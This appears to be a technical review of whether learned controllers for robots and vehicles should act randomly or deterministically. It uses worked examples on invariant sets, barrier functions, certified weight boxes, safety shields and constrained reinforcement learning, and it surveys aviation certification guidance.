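Call this probability p. Since no safe state has a higher one, the probability of leaving within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 1,000 steps the bound is about 3 percent, and for 100,000 steps about 96 percent.

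These upper bounds are very loose here because they assume the worst position at every step. Even if the disturbance stays at 0.1, the system hovers around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, almost seven standard deviations below the limit of 0.3. For any start within 0.2 of zero, the true probability of leaving within 100,000 steps is below one in two million, but a verifier who knows only the one-step figure cannot rule out a 96 percent probability of leaving. Most of the apparent danger in this case therefore comes from the weak proof method rather than the noise.

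Over infinite time, the system is nevertheless certain to leave the safe set. From every safe state, and under every disturbance, a large enough draw of e pushes it out. Such a draw is least likely when the system would otherwise land on zero, because e must then exceed 24 standard deviations in either direction. The probability q of a draw that large is tiny but positive, so the probability of remaining safe for N steps is at most (1 − q)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

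No bounded set is invariant here, for the same reason that none is for the lane-keeping car under Gaussian steering or for most Bayesian networks with unbounded weights.

### A theorem that promised too much

Researchers often use barrier functions to try to prove that a controller that reacts continuously can cancel unbounded noise before the noise does harm. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Without noise, the controller has to keep dh/dt ≥ −h, so h can fall only slowly when it is already small. This means h never reaches zero and the system never leaves the safe region.

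*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this rule to systems with continuous random noise by applying it to the expected rate of change of h. One of its theorems stated that a system under this rule stays safe for all time with probability 1.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with uncontrolled Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the rule holds. Yet Brownian motion does not stay positive. If it starts at 1, it has a 32 percent chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92 percent chance by time 100.

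The faulty proof split time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, then used induction from each interval to the next. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short, so the crossing times all coincide and the induction never gets past the first one. The paper by So and colleagues cites five papers that had gone on to use the guarantee.

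They also proved that a related method does work. A reciprocal barrier function grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region, and a controller that limits its expected growth keeps the system safe with probability 1. However, the controller must push inward with a force that grows without limit near the edge, unless the noise fades there. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reports the same need for unbounded control inputs.

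A push that grows without limit near the edge can still fail to keep the system from reaching it if the push grows too slowly. For constant noise, So and colleagues show that the system can still reach the edge with positive probability when the push is h^(−1/2). A push proportional to 1/h is enough to prevent this if it is at least half the noise variance divided by h.

No real steering motor has unlimited force, and a digital controller can't act between steps, however strong the motor. The noise in these results comes from the environment. The mathematics is the same if the controller adds the noise, but the designer can then reduce it near the edge.

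### Fleets, tests and accident investigations

Lechner and colleagues' point about large fleets also applies to the Gaussian example. With a steady disturbance of 0.1 and ten steps per second, one vehicle running nonstop would leave the safe region about once in 1,500 years. In a fleet of a million, a vehicle would leave it about every 13 hours.

The fleet argument is a good one against carelessly large noise but a weak one against very small noise. If the designer halves the standard deviation to 0.00625, the limit is almost 14 standard deviations from where the system hovers. The probability of being outside the limit on any one step then falls from about 2 in 10^12 to about 6 in 10^44, which is too small to matter for any fleet. Designers can rely on these tail probabilities more than on those for gusts, because they chose the distribution of the controller's noise.

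Deterministic controllers are also easier to test. If a randomized controller fails in a particular situation once in 1,000 tries, a tester has to repeat that situation about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the controller is deterministic and the simulator reproduces the situation exactly, one try is enough. Randomness also makes repairs harder to confirm. If a fault occurred in one run out of 50 and the repair did nothing, the controller still has a 36 percent chance of passing the next 50 runs.

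With a deterministic controller, testers don't need to try each situation repeatedly, but they still face the larger problem that there are far too many situations to try.

After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded inputs into a deterministic controller and recompute its actions. They can then change one input at a time to find out what mattered. For a randomized controller they also need a record of the random draws. That record takes little space, so the need to replay accidents is more an argument for good logging than for determinism. Interpreting the result may be harder, because the action that caused the accident could be a one-in-a-million draw from a distribution that the designer had approved. The investigators would then have to decide whether that was a defect.

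### Repeatability in current guidance

Aviation has the more detailed guidance of the two industries. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to analyse how much the learning algorithm's result depends on factors such as random initialisation, partly to help make the learning process repeatable. EASA lists reproducibility among the principles for managing data and software versions. It also asks for recordings that let investigators accurately reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before an accident.

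None of these three objectives requires a deployed controller to give the same output for the same input. But EASA defines a machine learning model as a "parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", and a controller that samples fits this definition only if the random draw counts as an input. The concept paper focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later issue.

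Removing the sampling may not make the machine repeatable either. EASA notes that graphics processors, which often run neural networks, can have "non-deterministic pipelining", and considers that they need their own guidance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a different distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, between "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. In the slide presentation *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for the field, wrote that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms", in contrast to AI that continues learning. A network with frozen weights that samples its actions is learned in the FAA's sense but not deterministic in the sense used here.

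Others in aviation use the word differently. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, about a European standards group on AI, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in general. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that existing avionics standards assume "deterministic testing", but that the outputs of trained models are "neither random nor unpredictable". General remarks about determinism in this literature are therefore poor evidence for or against sampled actions.

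EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International are drafting a joint standard, which EUROCAE aims to publish on December 31, 2026. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) slides, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, and excludes the two most critical levels of aviation software. The second issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

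ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) is a specification for AI in the safety-related systems of series-production vehicles. It covers properties that help a manufacturer argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk", without focusing on the details of any specific AI method. The FAA likewise defines safety assurance as justifying that risks are acceptable. Neither description requires proof that every possible run is safe.

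### When disturbances already make safety a matter of probability

Defenders of randomness can reply that real machines rarely have certain guarantees to lose. Gusts, sensor errors and broken parts already make the guarantee probabilistic, so a little noise from the controller changes the probability but not the kind of guarantee. Much verification research already aims for probabilistic guarantees. Wu and colleagues describe the usual goal as a probability of safety above a threshold that the user sets. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) seeks controllers for systems with random noise that, with at least a stated probability, reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

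The worked example supports the reply but also shows how much noise can raise the failure rate. If the bounded disturbance is replaced with Gaussian gusts that have a standard deviation of 0.05, no controller is surely safe. Under the deterministic rule u = −0.7x, the system is outside the safe region on about 2.0 steps in 10 million in the long run. Adding controller noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125, a quarter of the gusts', raises this to about 4.6 in 10 million. Both controllers have the same kind of guarantee, but the noise more than doubles the failure rate, so it would need to bring some other benefit to be justified.

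Engineers can also make a sure guarantee conditional. They can prove that the system is safe for all disturbances up to 0.1, measure the disturbances in operation, and stop the machine when they exceed that limit. A deterministic controller, or one with small bounded noise, can satisfy such a guarantee. With Gaussian sampling, the guarantee is false even when there are no disturbances, because the noise is unbounded, so measuring disturbances cannot make it true.

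A probabilistic safety proof can also depend on a guarantee that holds for every possible disturbance. Wu and colleagues certify safety over infinite time in two stages. They first compute an invariant set, using the limits of the disturbances but not their probabilities. From a finite sample of disturbances, they then certify a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches this set within a fixed number of steps while staying safe. The sample could be unrepresentative, so the result holds only with a stated level of confidence. If the controller adds Gaussian noise of the same variance in every state, as in the worked example, the first stage fails because the noise is unbounded, even when the physical disturbances are bounded.

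A machine with a limited mission should be tested for safety over a finite horizon, not over infinite time. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) does this, in line with verification practice for autonomous flight and cars, and seeks statistical guarantees, but it still looks for a deterministic controller. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also models the controller as a function from state to action. A deterministic controller makes the analysis simpler, but a finite-horizon guarantee does not require one. In the example with disturbances up to 0.1 and Gaussian controller noise, a designer who accepts a failure probability of one in a million over 100,000 steps can keep the noise.

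## The case for limiting randomness or switching it off after training

Noise is most useful while a controller is learning, and a guarantee only has to cover the controller that finally runs. Some researchers therefore train with randomness, then cut off the part of the distribution that could cause harm before they claim a guarantee. The resulting controller is still randomized but has a smaller support. Others switch the randomness off altogether, which leaves a deterministic controller that may behave differently from the one that was trained.

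### A box around the weights

Lechner and colleagues limit the weights of a Bayesian neural network. For example, suppose the lane-keeping car steers with u = −kx, where the single weight k has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the controller draws a new k at every step. The next position is (1 − k)x + w, with gusts w of up to 0.1. The sure guarantee is false because k can take any value. If the car is at 0.4 and meets the largest gust, any k below −1 takes it out of its lane.

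If the controller accepts only draws within two standard deviations of the mean, k stays between 0.3 and 0.7. A car within 0.4 of the centre then ends the step within 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.38 of it. So the positions within 0.4 form an invariant set, and the car is surely safe.

The same invariant set would still work if the limit were 2.5 standard deviations. The larger set of all positions in the lane, out to 0.9, works for limits up to almost 3.9. The amount of randomness the designer can keep therefore depends on finding a good invariant set. A failed proof does not show that the excluded weights are dangerous.

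A real network has many weights, so the permitted region is a box: each weight has to lie within a distance ε of its posterior mean. Lechner and colleagues train a second, deterministic network g to find the invariant set, which consists of all states x where g(x) is at least zero. The search is a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner trains g on sampled starting states, which belong in the set, and sampled unsafe states, which do not.
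2. The verifier looks for a state in the set and weights in the box that together lead to a next state outside the set.
3. If it finds none, it looks for a starting state outside the set, and then for an unsafe state inside it.
4. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and the learner trains g again.
5. If none of the three searches has a solution, the set is a certificate for that box.

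The designer then enlarges the box and repeats the loop, starting from the last successful g, until a proof fails or time runs out. In operation, the controller rejects any weights drawn from outside the certified box. The second step allows the weights to differ at every time step, so the certificate covers a controller that redraws its weights for each action as well as one that draws them once per run.

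Lechner and colleagues avoid multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values, which can make the verifier's search hard. They replace the weights with a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's input. Their neurons output either zero or a positive number, so the input to a neuron in the next layer is smallest when all its weights are at the bottom of their ranges and largest when all are at the top. Weights in the box can produce every value in between, so the replacement loses no precision. The first layer needs extra constraints because its inputs are measurements, which can be negative. If the system's dynamics are piecewise linear, a standard mixed-integer linear solver can then do the search.

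### How much randomness the boxes keep

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a task in which an agent must avoid an approaching intruder. They tested two versions of each controller, one in which the first layer had fixed weights and only the output layer was Bayesian, and one in which all layers were Bayesian. The table gives the largest box they certified, in standard deviations of a weight.

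| Task | Bayesian layers | Certified box | Run time | Spread kept per weight | Whole-network draws inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Output only | 2 | 760 s | 88% | 45% |
| Linear system | All | 0.5 | 96 s | 28% | 1 in 10^27 |
| Pendulum | Output only | 2 | 40 s | 88% | 45% |
| Pendulum | All | 1.5 | 877 s | 74% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Collision avoidance | Output only | 2 | 154 s | 88% | 9% |
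| Collision avoidance | All | 1.5 | 225 s | 74% | 1 in 15 million |

The last two columns follow from the sizes of the boxes and networks, if all weights and biases in the Bayesian layers are independent and Gaussian. When a Gaussian is cut off at a standard deviations on each side, the fraction of its standard deviation that remains is

√(1 − 2aφ(a)/p),

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and p is the probability of a draw within the limits. For a = 2, p is 0.954 and the result is 0.88. For a = 0.5, p is 0.383 and the result is 0.28.

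These results depended on good training examples for g. The boxes in the table come from runs in which the learner also received random states from across the state space, each labelled by simulating whether it led to an unsafe state. Without these, the search found no certificate for either collision avoidance controller. It also failed in five of the six cases without retraining on counterexamples. The tests were also limited to controllers with 16 hidden neurons each and systems with no disturbances.

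The controller should redraw each weight separately until it is within its limits, rather than draw a whole network and reject it if any weight is out of bounds. The last column shows that, for the linear system with all layers Bayesian, drawing whole networks would almost never produce an acceptable one. For independent weights, redrawing them separately gives the same distribution, and even at 0.5 standard deviations it takes only about 2.6 draws per weight on average.

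The truncated distribution keeps less of the original uncertainty as the box gets smaller. In a Bayesian output layer, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean reduces each weight's spread by 12 percent. The output's spread falls by the same percentage because the output is a weighted sum of fixed hidden values. At 0.5 standard deviations, each weight loses almost three quarters of its spread, and the controller's output reflects far less uncertainty than its data justify.

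Restricting the posterior to the box also removes its tails completely, however large the box is. This has the same effect as learning that the right weights lie inside the box. But verification shows only that the weights inside are safe, which is no evidence that they fit the data better. A designer who needs the original uncertainty, for example to detect unfamiliar situations, can keep the full posterior for that and use the truncated one to choose actions. The certificate then still holds, unless the full posterior is also used to trigger actions that the proof did not cover.

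Lechner and colleagues also sketch how to use the boxes during training. The controller explores with weights from a certified box, and each update must keep the mean weights inside that box. The network with the new mean weights is then safe, but a box of the same size around them would extend beyond the certified one. The designer therefore needs a new certificate before each round of exploration, and a single search in their tests took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

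### Confining the actions

The designer can also leave the weights unchanged and limit the actions. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, Gros and Zanon build random controllers that choose only from a safe set of actions. An action is in the safe set for a state if the system can stay within its limits from then on, whatever the disturbances. To check this, a planner computes every state that could follow the action and looks for a deterministic fallback controller that would keep the system within its limits from any of those states onward.

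If the lane-keeping car's steering is strong enough to bring it back from anywhere in the lane, an action u is safe when x + u is within 0.8 of the centre, which leaves 0.1 for the gust. A filter that applies this rule to the Gaussian controller u = −0.5x + 0.1z rejects only draws of z beyond ±8 when the car is at the centre. At 0.7, it rejects draws above 4.5, about three in a million. The filter changes the controller's behaviour very little but makes the sure guarantee true. It keeps more randomness than a fixed cut-off at two standard deviations because it intervenes only near the edge.

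Gros and Zanon compare three ways to draw random actions from the safe set:

- The controller draws from a Gaussian and redraws until the action is safe. For a complex system, each check means solving an optimisation problem.
- The controller gives actions with a lower planning cost a higher probability and unsafe actions none. Sampling from this distribution usually takes many optimisations per action.
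- The controller adds a random term to the planner's objective and leaves its safety constraints unchanged. One draw and one optimisation give an action that is safe by construction.

Gros and Zanon prefer the third option, but it has a side effect. When the random term pushes towards an unsafe action, the planner stops at the boundary of the safe set, so a lot of probability collects there. They smooth the distribution to make learning possible, but with little smoothing the actions still cluster near the boundary. A small error in the boundary's position then matters more than it would for a controller that rarely goes near it.

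A run-time shield applies the same idea to an existing controller. It checks each proposed action before the motors receive it, and if the action is unsafe, it either triggers another draw or substitutes a fallback action. Redrawing has no fixed time limit, so a shield on a real machine with a deadline also needs a fallback action that is known to be safe. For example, if only 5 percent of draws are safe in some state, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 draws in a row are all unsafe.

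With a shield, the safety proof relies only on every executed action being in the safe set, so it holds even if the network is large, random or badly trained. A designer with a reliable shield therefore does not need a deterministic network to get a guarantee that holds with certainty. Instead of the network, the designer has to verify the shield's code, its response time and, above all, the model it uses to compute the safe set.

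### When the model is wrong

Suppose the gusts reach 0.15 instead of 0.1. The shield still accepts an action that takes the car to 0.8, and a gust can then push it to 0.95, outside the lane. This would be extremely rare with the Gaussian controller, but the sure guarantee no longer holds. The unshielded rule u = −0.5x keeps the car in its lane with gusts of up to 0.45, because it always steers well away from the edge. The designer can build a margin into the shield too, for example by accepting only actions that take the car to within 0.7 of the middle of the lane, which allows for gusts of up to 0.2.

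If the model is wrong, an unexpected disturbance can also push the machine into a state where the shield has no safe action to allow. A controller that redraws until it finds a safe action then keeps drawing forever. The fallback, which the original proof does not cover, has to limit the damage.

Gros and Zanon's method surrounds the model's prediction with a band that must contain every possible next state. Models often come from data, and Gros and Zanon state that a band fitted to observed transitions is certain to contain every such state only if the data set is infinite and sufficiently informative. With finite data, the probability of safety is below 1, and they do not calculate it. For example, if a designer sets the limit at the largest of 1,000 independent gusts, the next gust has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. At ten steps per second, the first such gust could easily come within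 minutes. That gust may not cause an accident, but the safety proof no longer applies. A deterministic controller verified with the same model has the same weakness.

Safety limits also distort learning. The controller has to try other actions to find out whether they are better than its usual one, and near the safety boundary it can deviate in only one direction. If the usual action lies exactly on the boundary and the controller rejects unsafe Gaussian draws, the average deviation is 0.8 standard deviations instead of zero. In the companion paper on deterministic controllers, this biases the estimate of how to improve the controller unless the algorithm corrects for it.

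### Learning with noise and deploying without it

Switching the noise off after training removes the need to bound it in operation. Montenegro and colleagues (2025) prove that, for constrained problems, this can lead to a nearly optimal deterministic controller. Their algorithm gives each cost limit a weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. It adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce the task's cost plus the weighted violations. A small penalty on large weights, with strength ω, helps the final controller converge, not just the average over training.

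The central step is a bound on what changes when the noise goes to zero. For each average cost,

|cost with noise − cost without noise| ≤ Lσ√d.

Here σ is the noise level, d is the number of noisy quantities, and L measures how sharply the cost can change as they vary. With L = 2, σ = 0.1 and four noisy motors, the difference is at most 0.4, and halving the noise halves this bound. If the noisy controller meets a limit of 10, the deterministic one has an average cost of at most 10.4. Training the noisy controller to a limit of 9.6 therefore keeps the deterministic one within 10 on average.

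For noise on the actions, d is the number of action dimensions, and L also grows with the length of the run. For noise on the network's parameters, d is the number of parameters. Montenegro and colleagues therefore expect action noise to cause more trouble in long tasks and parameter noise to cause more trouble in large networks.

Low noise slows learning because it gives the algorithm a less reliable estimate of which way to change the parameters. If the designer reduces σ and ω in proportion to the target error, the amount of data needed grows at least with the sixth power of the inverse error, and with the eighth under weaker assumptions. Halving the error then takes 64 to 256 times as much data, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Montenegro and colleagues concede that such low noise may be impractical.

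Even then, the bound leaves a constant error. The largest Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm permits grows in proportion to 1/ω, and the bound on the loss from switching off randomness includes that maximum multiplied by σ. If σ and ω shrink in proportion, this product stays constant. The real loss may be much smaller, since the multiplier that solves the problem can be far below the maximum, but the theorem does not guarantee that the loss vanishes when σ and ω shrink this way.

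The proof also relies on strong assumptions. One is that wherever the slope of the combined objective is nearly zero, the controller is close to the best one, up to a fixed error, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. This holds for some simple controllers, but designers rarely know whether it holds for a neural network. Another is that the average costs change smoothly with the controller. A collision can violate this, because a tiny change in steering may turn a near miss into a crash.

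The constraints apply only to expected cost, so even a controller that met them perfectly could exceed the limit on a single run. The same is true of the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2δ that every controller it runs during learning has an expected cost within the limit.

### The same controller with and without noise

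The best evidence on switching off randomness after training comes from experiments that run the same learned parameters with and without it. Montenegro and colleagues did this with two simulated robots, a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, and limited the average energy that the controls used. They trained at five noise levels, with variances from 0.01 to 1, and then measured performance and energy use with the noise on and off. When the noise is applied to the actions, switching it off means always taking the most likely action.

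The cost difference between the noisy and deterministic versions grew with the noise level, as the bound suggests. The performance difference also grew with the noise level when the noise was on the actions. When the noise was on the parameters, it did so only where the controller had learned to perform reasonably well. An intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic controller within the cost limit, because too little noise slows learning and too much makes the deployed controller too different from the trained one.

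In three other environments, switching off the randomness did not worsen compliance with the cost limit. In a grid world, the deterministic and noisy versions behaved almost identically. In a linear control task with noise on the actions, the deterministic version had a clearly lower cost and consistently met the limit. In a simulated robot task, the deterministic versions violated the limit less than the noisy ones.

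Part of this advantage may be arithmetic. If the cost function is the square of the action, zero-mean noise adds its variance to the average cost, and switching it off removes that amount. Limits on energy therefore tend to favour the deterministic version. The results provide little evidence about collisions, where the machine may need the noise to get past an obstacle.

Experiments that train a random controller and a deterministic one separately do not measure the effect of switching off randomness after training. The deterministic head that Liu and colleagues tested exceeded its cost limit on average, but they trained it separately, so their result does not show what would have happened if they had taken the mean action of the random head.

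A comparison on a simulated quadcopter is also easy to misread. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2024) compares a controller trained with SAC, which uses an entropy bonus, to one trained with the deterministic TD3. Each had to bring the quadcopter to a fixed point one metre above the ground.

When trained from starting positions up to half a metre to each side, both controllers stabilised the quadcopter from the most extreme of these positions. Outside the training range, the TD3 controller crashed from 0.8 metres to each side, while the SAC controller succeeded from 1.5 metres. The researchers then widened the training range to 2.5 metres. The TD3 controller crashed from the most extreme corner of this range, but the SAC controller succeeded there and from 3.5 metres.

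However, neither controller was random at test time. Mahran and colleagues trained the SAC controller with sampled actions but flew it only with deterministic ones, in a simulator that was also deterministic. The experiment therefore supports training with randomness and deploying without it, but provides no evidence that a quadcopter is safer if it samples its actions in flight.

The evidence for random training is limited. The test results come from single flights from a few starting positions, and the two algorithms differ in more than their randomness. The kind of randomness also mattered. In the larger training area, the TD3 controller first improved and then deteriorated, and adding more noise worsened the deterioration. The SAC controller also deteriorated when Mahran and colleagues added external noise to its actions, but not when it relied on its own adjustable entropy bonus.

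### Checking the controller that will run

A guarantee for the randomized controller covers the deterministic version only in some cases. A guarantee that holds for every possible random draw carries over if the deterministic controller always does something the randomized one could have done. For example, Lechner and colleagues certify a network for all weights within a box centred on the mean weights, so the certificate also covers the network that always uses the mean weights.

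A probabilistic guarantee for a randomized controller does not carry over to its mode version, which always takes the most probable action. Suppose a vehicle drives along a corridor that ends in a wall after 100 steps, and a single turn into a side aisle at any step avoids the wall. A controller that goes straight with a probability of 90 percent at each step and otherwise turns hits the wall in about one run in 38,000. The mode version always goes straight, so it hits the wall every time.

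The same can happen with a limit on average cost. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) analyses a controller that trains with sampled actions, runs with deterministic ones, and must bring part of the system's state close to a target by the end of a run. If the final value is a linear function of the actions plus a constant, the deterministic run ends at the average of the sampled runs. The deterministic run then misses the permitted range by no more than the sampled runs do on average, so switching off the randomness is harmless.

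A controller that passes tests with its randomness on can fail with it off if the final value is a curved function of the action. Suppose the final value is the square of a single action, the target is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The controller's mean action is 0, and it randomly adds either +1 or −1. Every sampled run ends exactly at 1 and passes, but the deterministic run uses the mean action, ends at 0 and misses the permitted range by 0.9. Tests on sampled runs therefore certify only the sampled controller.

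The designer has to repeat the tests or the proof with the noise off, using the software that will run on the machine. If the deterministic version fails, further training with less noise may narrow the gap between it and the sampled controller. The designer can also deploy the sampled controller, which already has a guarantee.

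## When a randomized controller can beat every deterministic one

The vehicle in the corridor hits the wall every time if it always takes its most probable action. But a deterministic controller that turns into the side aisle at the first step never hits the wall, while the randomized controller crashes in one run in 38,000. In a large class of problems, some deterministic controller does at least as well as any randomized one. Outside that class, randomness can help, though memory, a serial number or a better sensor would often help more.

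### The averaging argument

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between left and right at two junctions and flips a fair coin at each. The four possible pairs of choices have failure probabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 5 percent, so the robot fails in 3 percent of runs, the average of the four. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so at least one fixed pair of choices is at least as safe as flipping coins. Here the best pair fails in 1 percent of runs.

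In general, let pᵢ be the probability that the controller's draws come out as sequence i. With those draws it behaves like a deterministic controller, which has some failure probability Fᵢ. The randomized controller's failure probability is

F = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + …,

so at least one Fᵢ is no larger than F.

*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) extends the argument to endless runs, where the sum becomes an integral. The proof treats the random numbers as a list, one per step, fixed before the run begins. Given the list, each action depends only on what the controller has observed so far. The randomized controller's probability of success is the average over all such lists, so at least one list, like a random seed, succeeds with at least that probability, although the argument doesn't identify which one.

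The argument relies on four conditions:

- The system follows a single set of probabilities, which the designer must also know in order to find the good controller.
- Nothing in the system reacts to the controller's probabilities, and its draws are independent of the disturbances.
- Success means one probability or one average.
- The deterministic controller can use the time and its past observations.

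*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that some optimal controller is deterministic and uses only the current state when three conditions hold. The controller must see the full state, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the goal must be a total reward in which later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step.

The argument also works when every run must be safe. If a randomized controller is surely safe, so are the deterministic controllers in its support, and at least one of them achieves at least the same average reward. A designer with this requirement therefore loses no reward by choosing a deterministic controller with memory, provided the other conditions hold.

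The condition about a single average excludes some common measures of risk. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty*, by Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, shows that several measures that penalise deviation from the mean can favour random decisions even when all the probabilities are known. Suppose a designer scores each option by adding three times the average distance from the mean to the average cost. Option A costs 4 with probability 3/4 and 8 otherwise. Option B costs 4 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. A scores 9.5 and B scores 7.5, but choosing between them with a fair coin scores 7, the lowest and therefore best result. The coin's advantage in this example comes from a weakness in the score, since B is plainly the better option and using the coin instead raises the average cost from 3 to 4.

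### Spending a risk allowance

When expected cost is limited, a randomized controller can earn a higher average reward than any deterministic one. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and has a cost of 1, a slow route earns 4 and has no cost, and the average cost per run must not exceed 0.2. Only the slow route meets the limit, so the best deterministic controller earns 4. A controller that takes the fast route with probability p has an average cost of p and an average reward of 4 + 6p. The largest p the limit allows is 0.2, which gives an average reward of 5.2.

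The averaging argument fails because neither route the coin can pick is good enough by itself. The fast route earns more than 5.2 but breaks the limit, and the slow route meets the limit but earns less than 5.2.

The randomized controller earns the extra 1.2 by using up the risk allowance, and no run becomes safer. If a cost of 1 means a collision, the slow controller never collides and the randomized one collides in one run in five. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a limit on the probability of an unsafe run, because a limit on expected cost can be met even when every run has violations. But if the probability limit permits collisions in 20 percent of runs, the same mixture is still the best choice, because it again uses the whole allowance. If the limit permits none, the best randomized and deterministic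 controllers both take the slow route and earn 4.

The gain depends on how the fast route's collision risk compares with the limit. If the route always causes a collision and the limit is one in a million, randomizing adds only six millionths to the reward. If the route causes a collision on two runs in a million, the controller can take it half the time and earn an average reward of 7.

A deterministic rule can use the allowance too. An operator could send every fifth trip along the fast route, or the controller could read an unpredictable and otherwise irrelevant digit from a sensor and take the fast route when the digit is 0 or 1. That controller is deterministic because it always responds the same way to the same reading, but it collides as often as the one that flips a coin.

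### Finding a good deterministic controller

Good deterministic controllers can be hard to find under such limits. Suppose a trip has three optional shortcuts and a budget of 10 units. The first shortcut gains 10 and uses 6 units, and the other two each gain 8 and use 5. A randomized controller can always take the first and take the second 80 percent of the time, which gains 16.4 on average and uses an average of exactly 10 units. The best a deterministic controller with a fixed plan can do is gain 16 by taking the second and third, because taking the first leaves too little budget for either of the others.

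This is the knapsack problem. Three short cuts have only eight combinations, which are easy to check, but 50 have about 10^15. The randomized version is much easier, since the controller can take the short cuts in order of gain per unit of budget used until the budget runs out. The coin adds only 0.4 to the gain, because it just fills the last part of the budget.

For finite problems with a limit on expected cost, linear programming finds the best randomized controller efficiently. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard and presents an algorithm that approximates it. If no deterministic controller meets the limit, the algorithm correctly reports that. Otherwise, it returns one that meets the limit and earns within ε of the best possible reward.

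The algorithm reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost controller that earns a required reward. The controller tracks the state and a demand, which is the average reward it still has to earn. At every step it chooses an action and sets a new demand for each possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must be at least the current demand. Suppose the demand is 5, and an action earns 1 and leads to either of two states with equal probability. The controller can then set the new demands to 4 in both states, or to 6 in one and 2 in the other.

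Choosing the lowest-cost split is another knapsack problem. The algorithm makes it manageable by rounding the demands down to a grid and choosing them for one possible next state at a time. A finer grid brings the reward closer to optimal but takes longer to compute. The resulting controller can act differently on two visits to the same state if the demand has changed, so it is deterministic only if the demand counts as part of the state.

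In McMahan's bound, the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, the fifth power of the number of states and the cube of 1/ε. Doubling the number of steps can multiply the time by 128. With 100 steps and 1,000 states, these two factors alone come to 10^29. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle but is not practical for large problems. It also limits how large the largest reward can be for a problem of a given size. A second version guarantees a chosen percentage of the best reward and requires nonnegative rewards. Gradient methods such as that of Montenegro and colleagues can train neural networks, but under stronger assumptions.

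McMahan's method covers limits on expected cost, limits on total cost that must hold with probability 1, and limits on the running total at every step. It does not cover several limits at once, or a limit on the probability of failure, which many machines need because gusts make it impossible to rule out failure. In those cases even finding one deterministic controller that meets the requirements is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximate solution unless P equals NP.

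Learning can also go wrong under a probability limit. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want deterministic controllers because they are easier to explain. Their example has two positions in a row, with failure beyond the left one and the goal beyond the right one. At the left position, the controller chooses a direction and moves that way 70 percent of the time. At the right position, it has no choice; it reaches the goal 30 percent of the time and otherwise goes back. It should finish quickly, which favours left, but fail in at most 85 percent of runs, a limit too loose for anything but a toy problem.

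Always choosing right fails in 59 percent of runs, and always choosing left fails in 89 percent. A learner that currently chooses right calculates that choosing left once, and right from then on, would fail in 82 percent. It concludes that left is acceptable and switches to always choosing left. It then finds a failure rate of 89 percent, so it switches back to right, and the cycle repeats.

A randomized controller that chooses left slightly more than 80 percent of the time would reach the limit exactly. But a deterministic controller with one bit of memory can also meet the limit by going left on its first visit and right on later ones. It fails 82 percent of the time, the same rate that misled the learner.

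### Positions that look alike

Randomness can also help a controller that has no memory and cannot see the full state. Suppose a cleaning robot's charging station is in the middle of a short corridor, with one position on each side of it and a wall at each end. The sensors give the same reading in both positions, and the robot is equally likely to start in either. If it always goes right, it finds the station from the left position but pushes against the wall forever from the right one. If it always goes left, the reverse happens, so each fixed rule fails half the time.

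A robot that flips a fair coin at every step needs two steps on average. After ten steps it is still searching in about one run in 1,000, and it eventually finds the station with probability 1.

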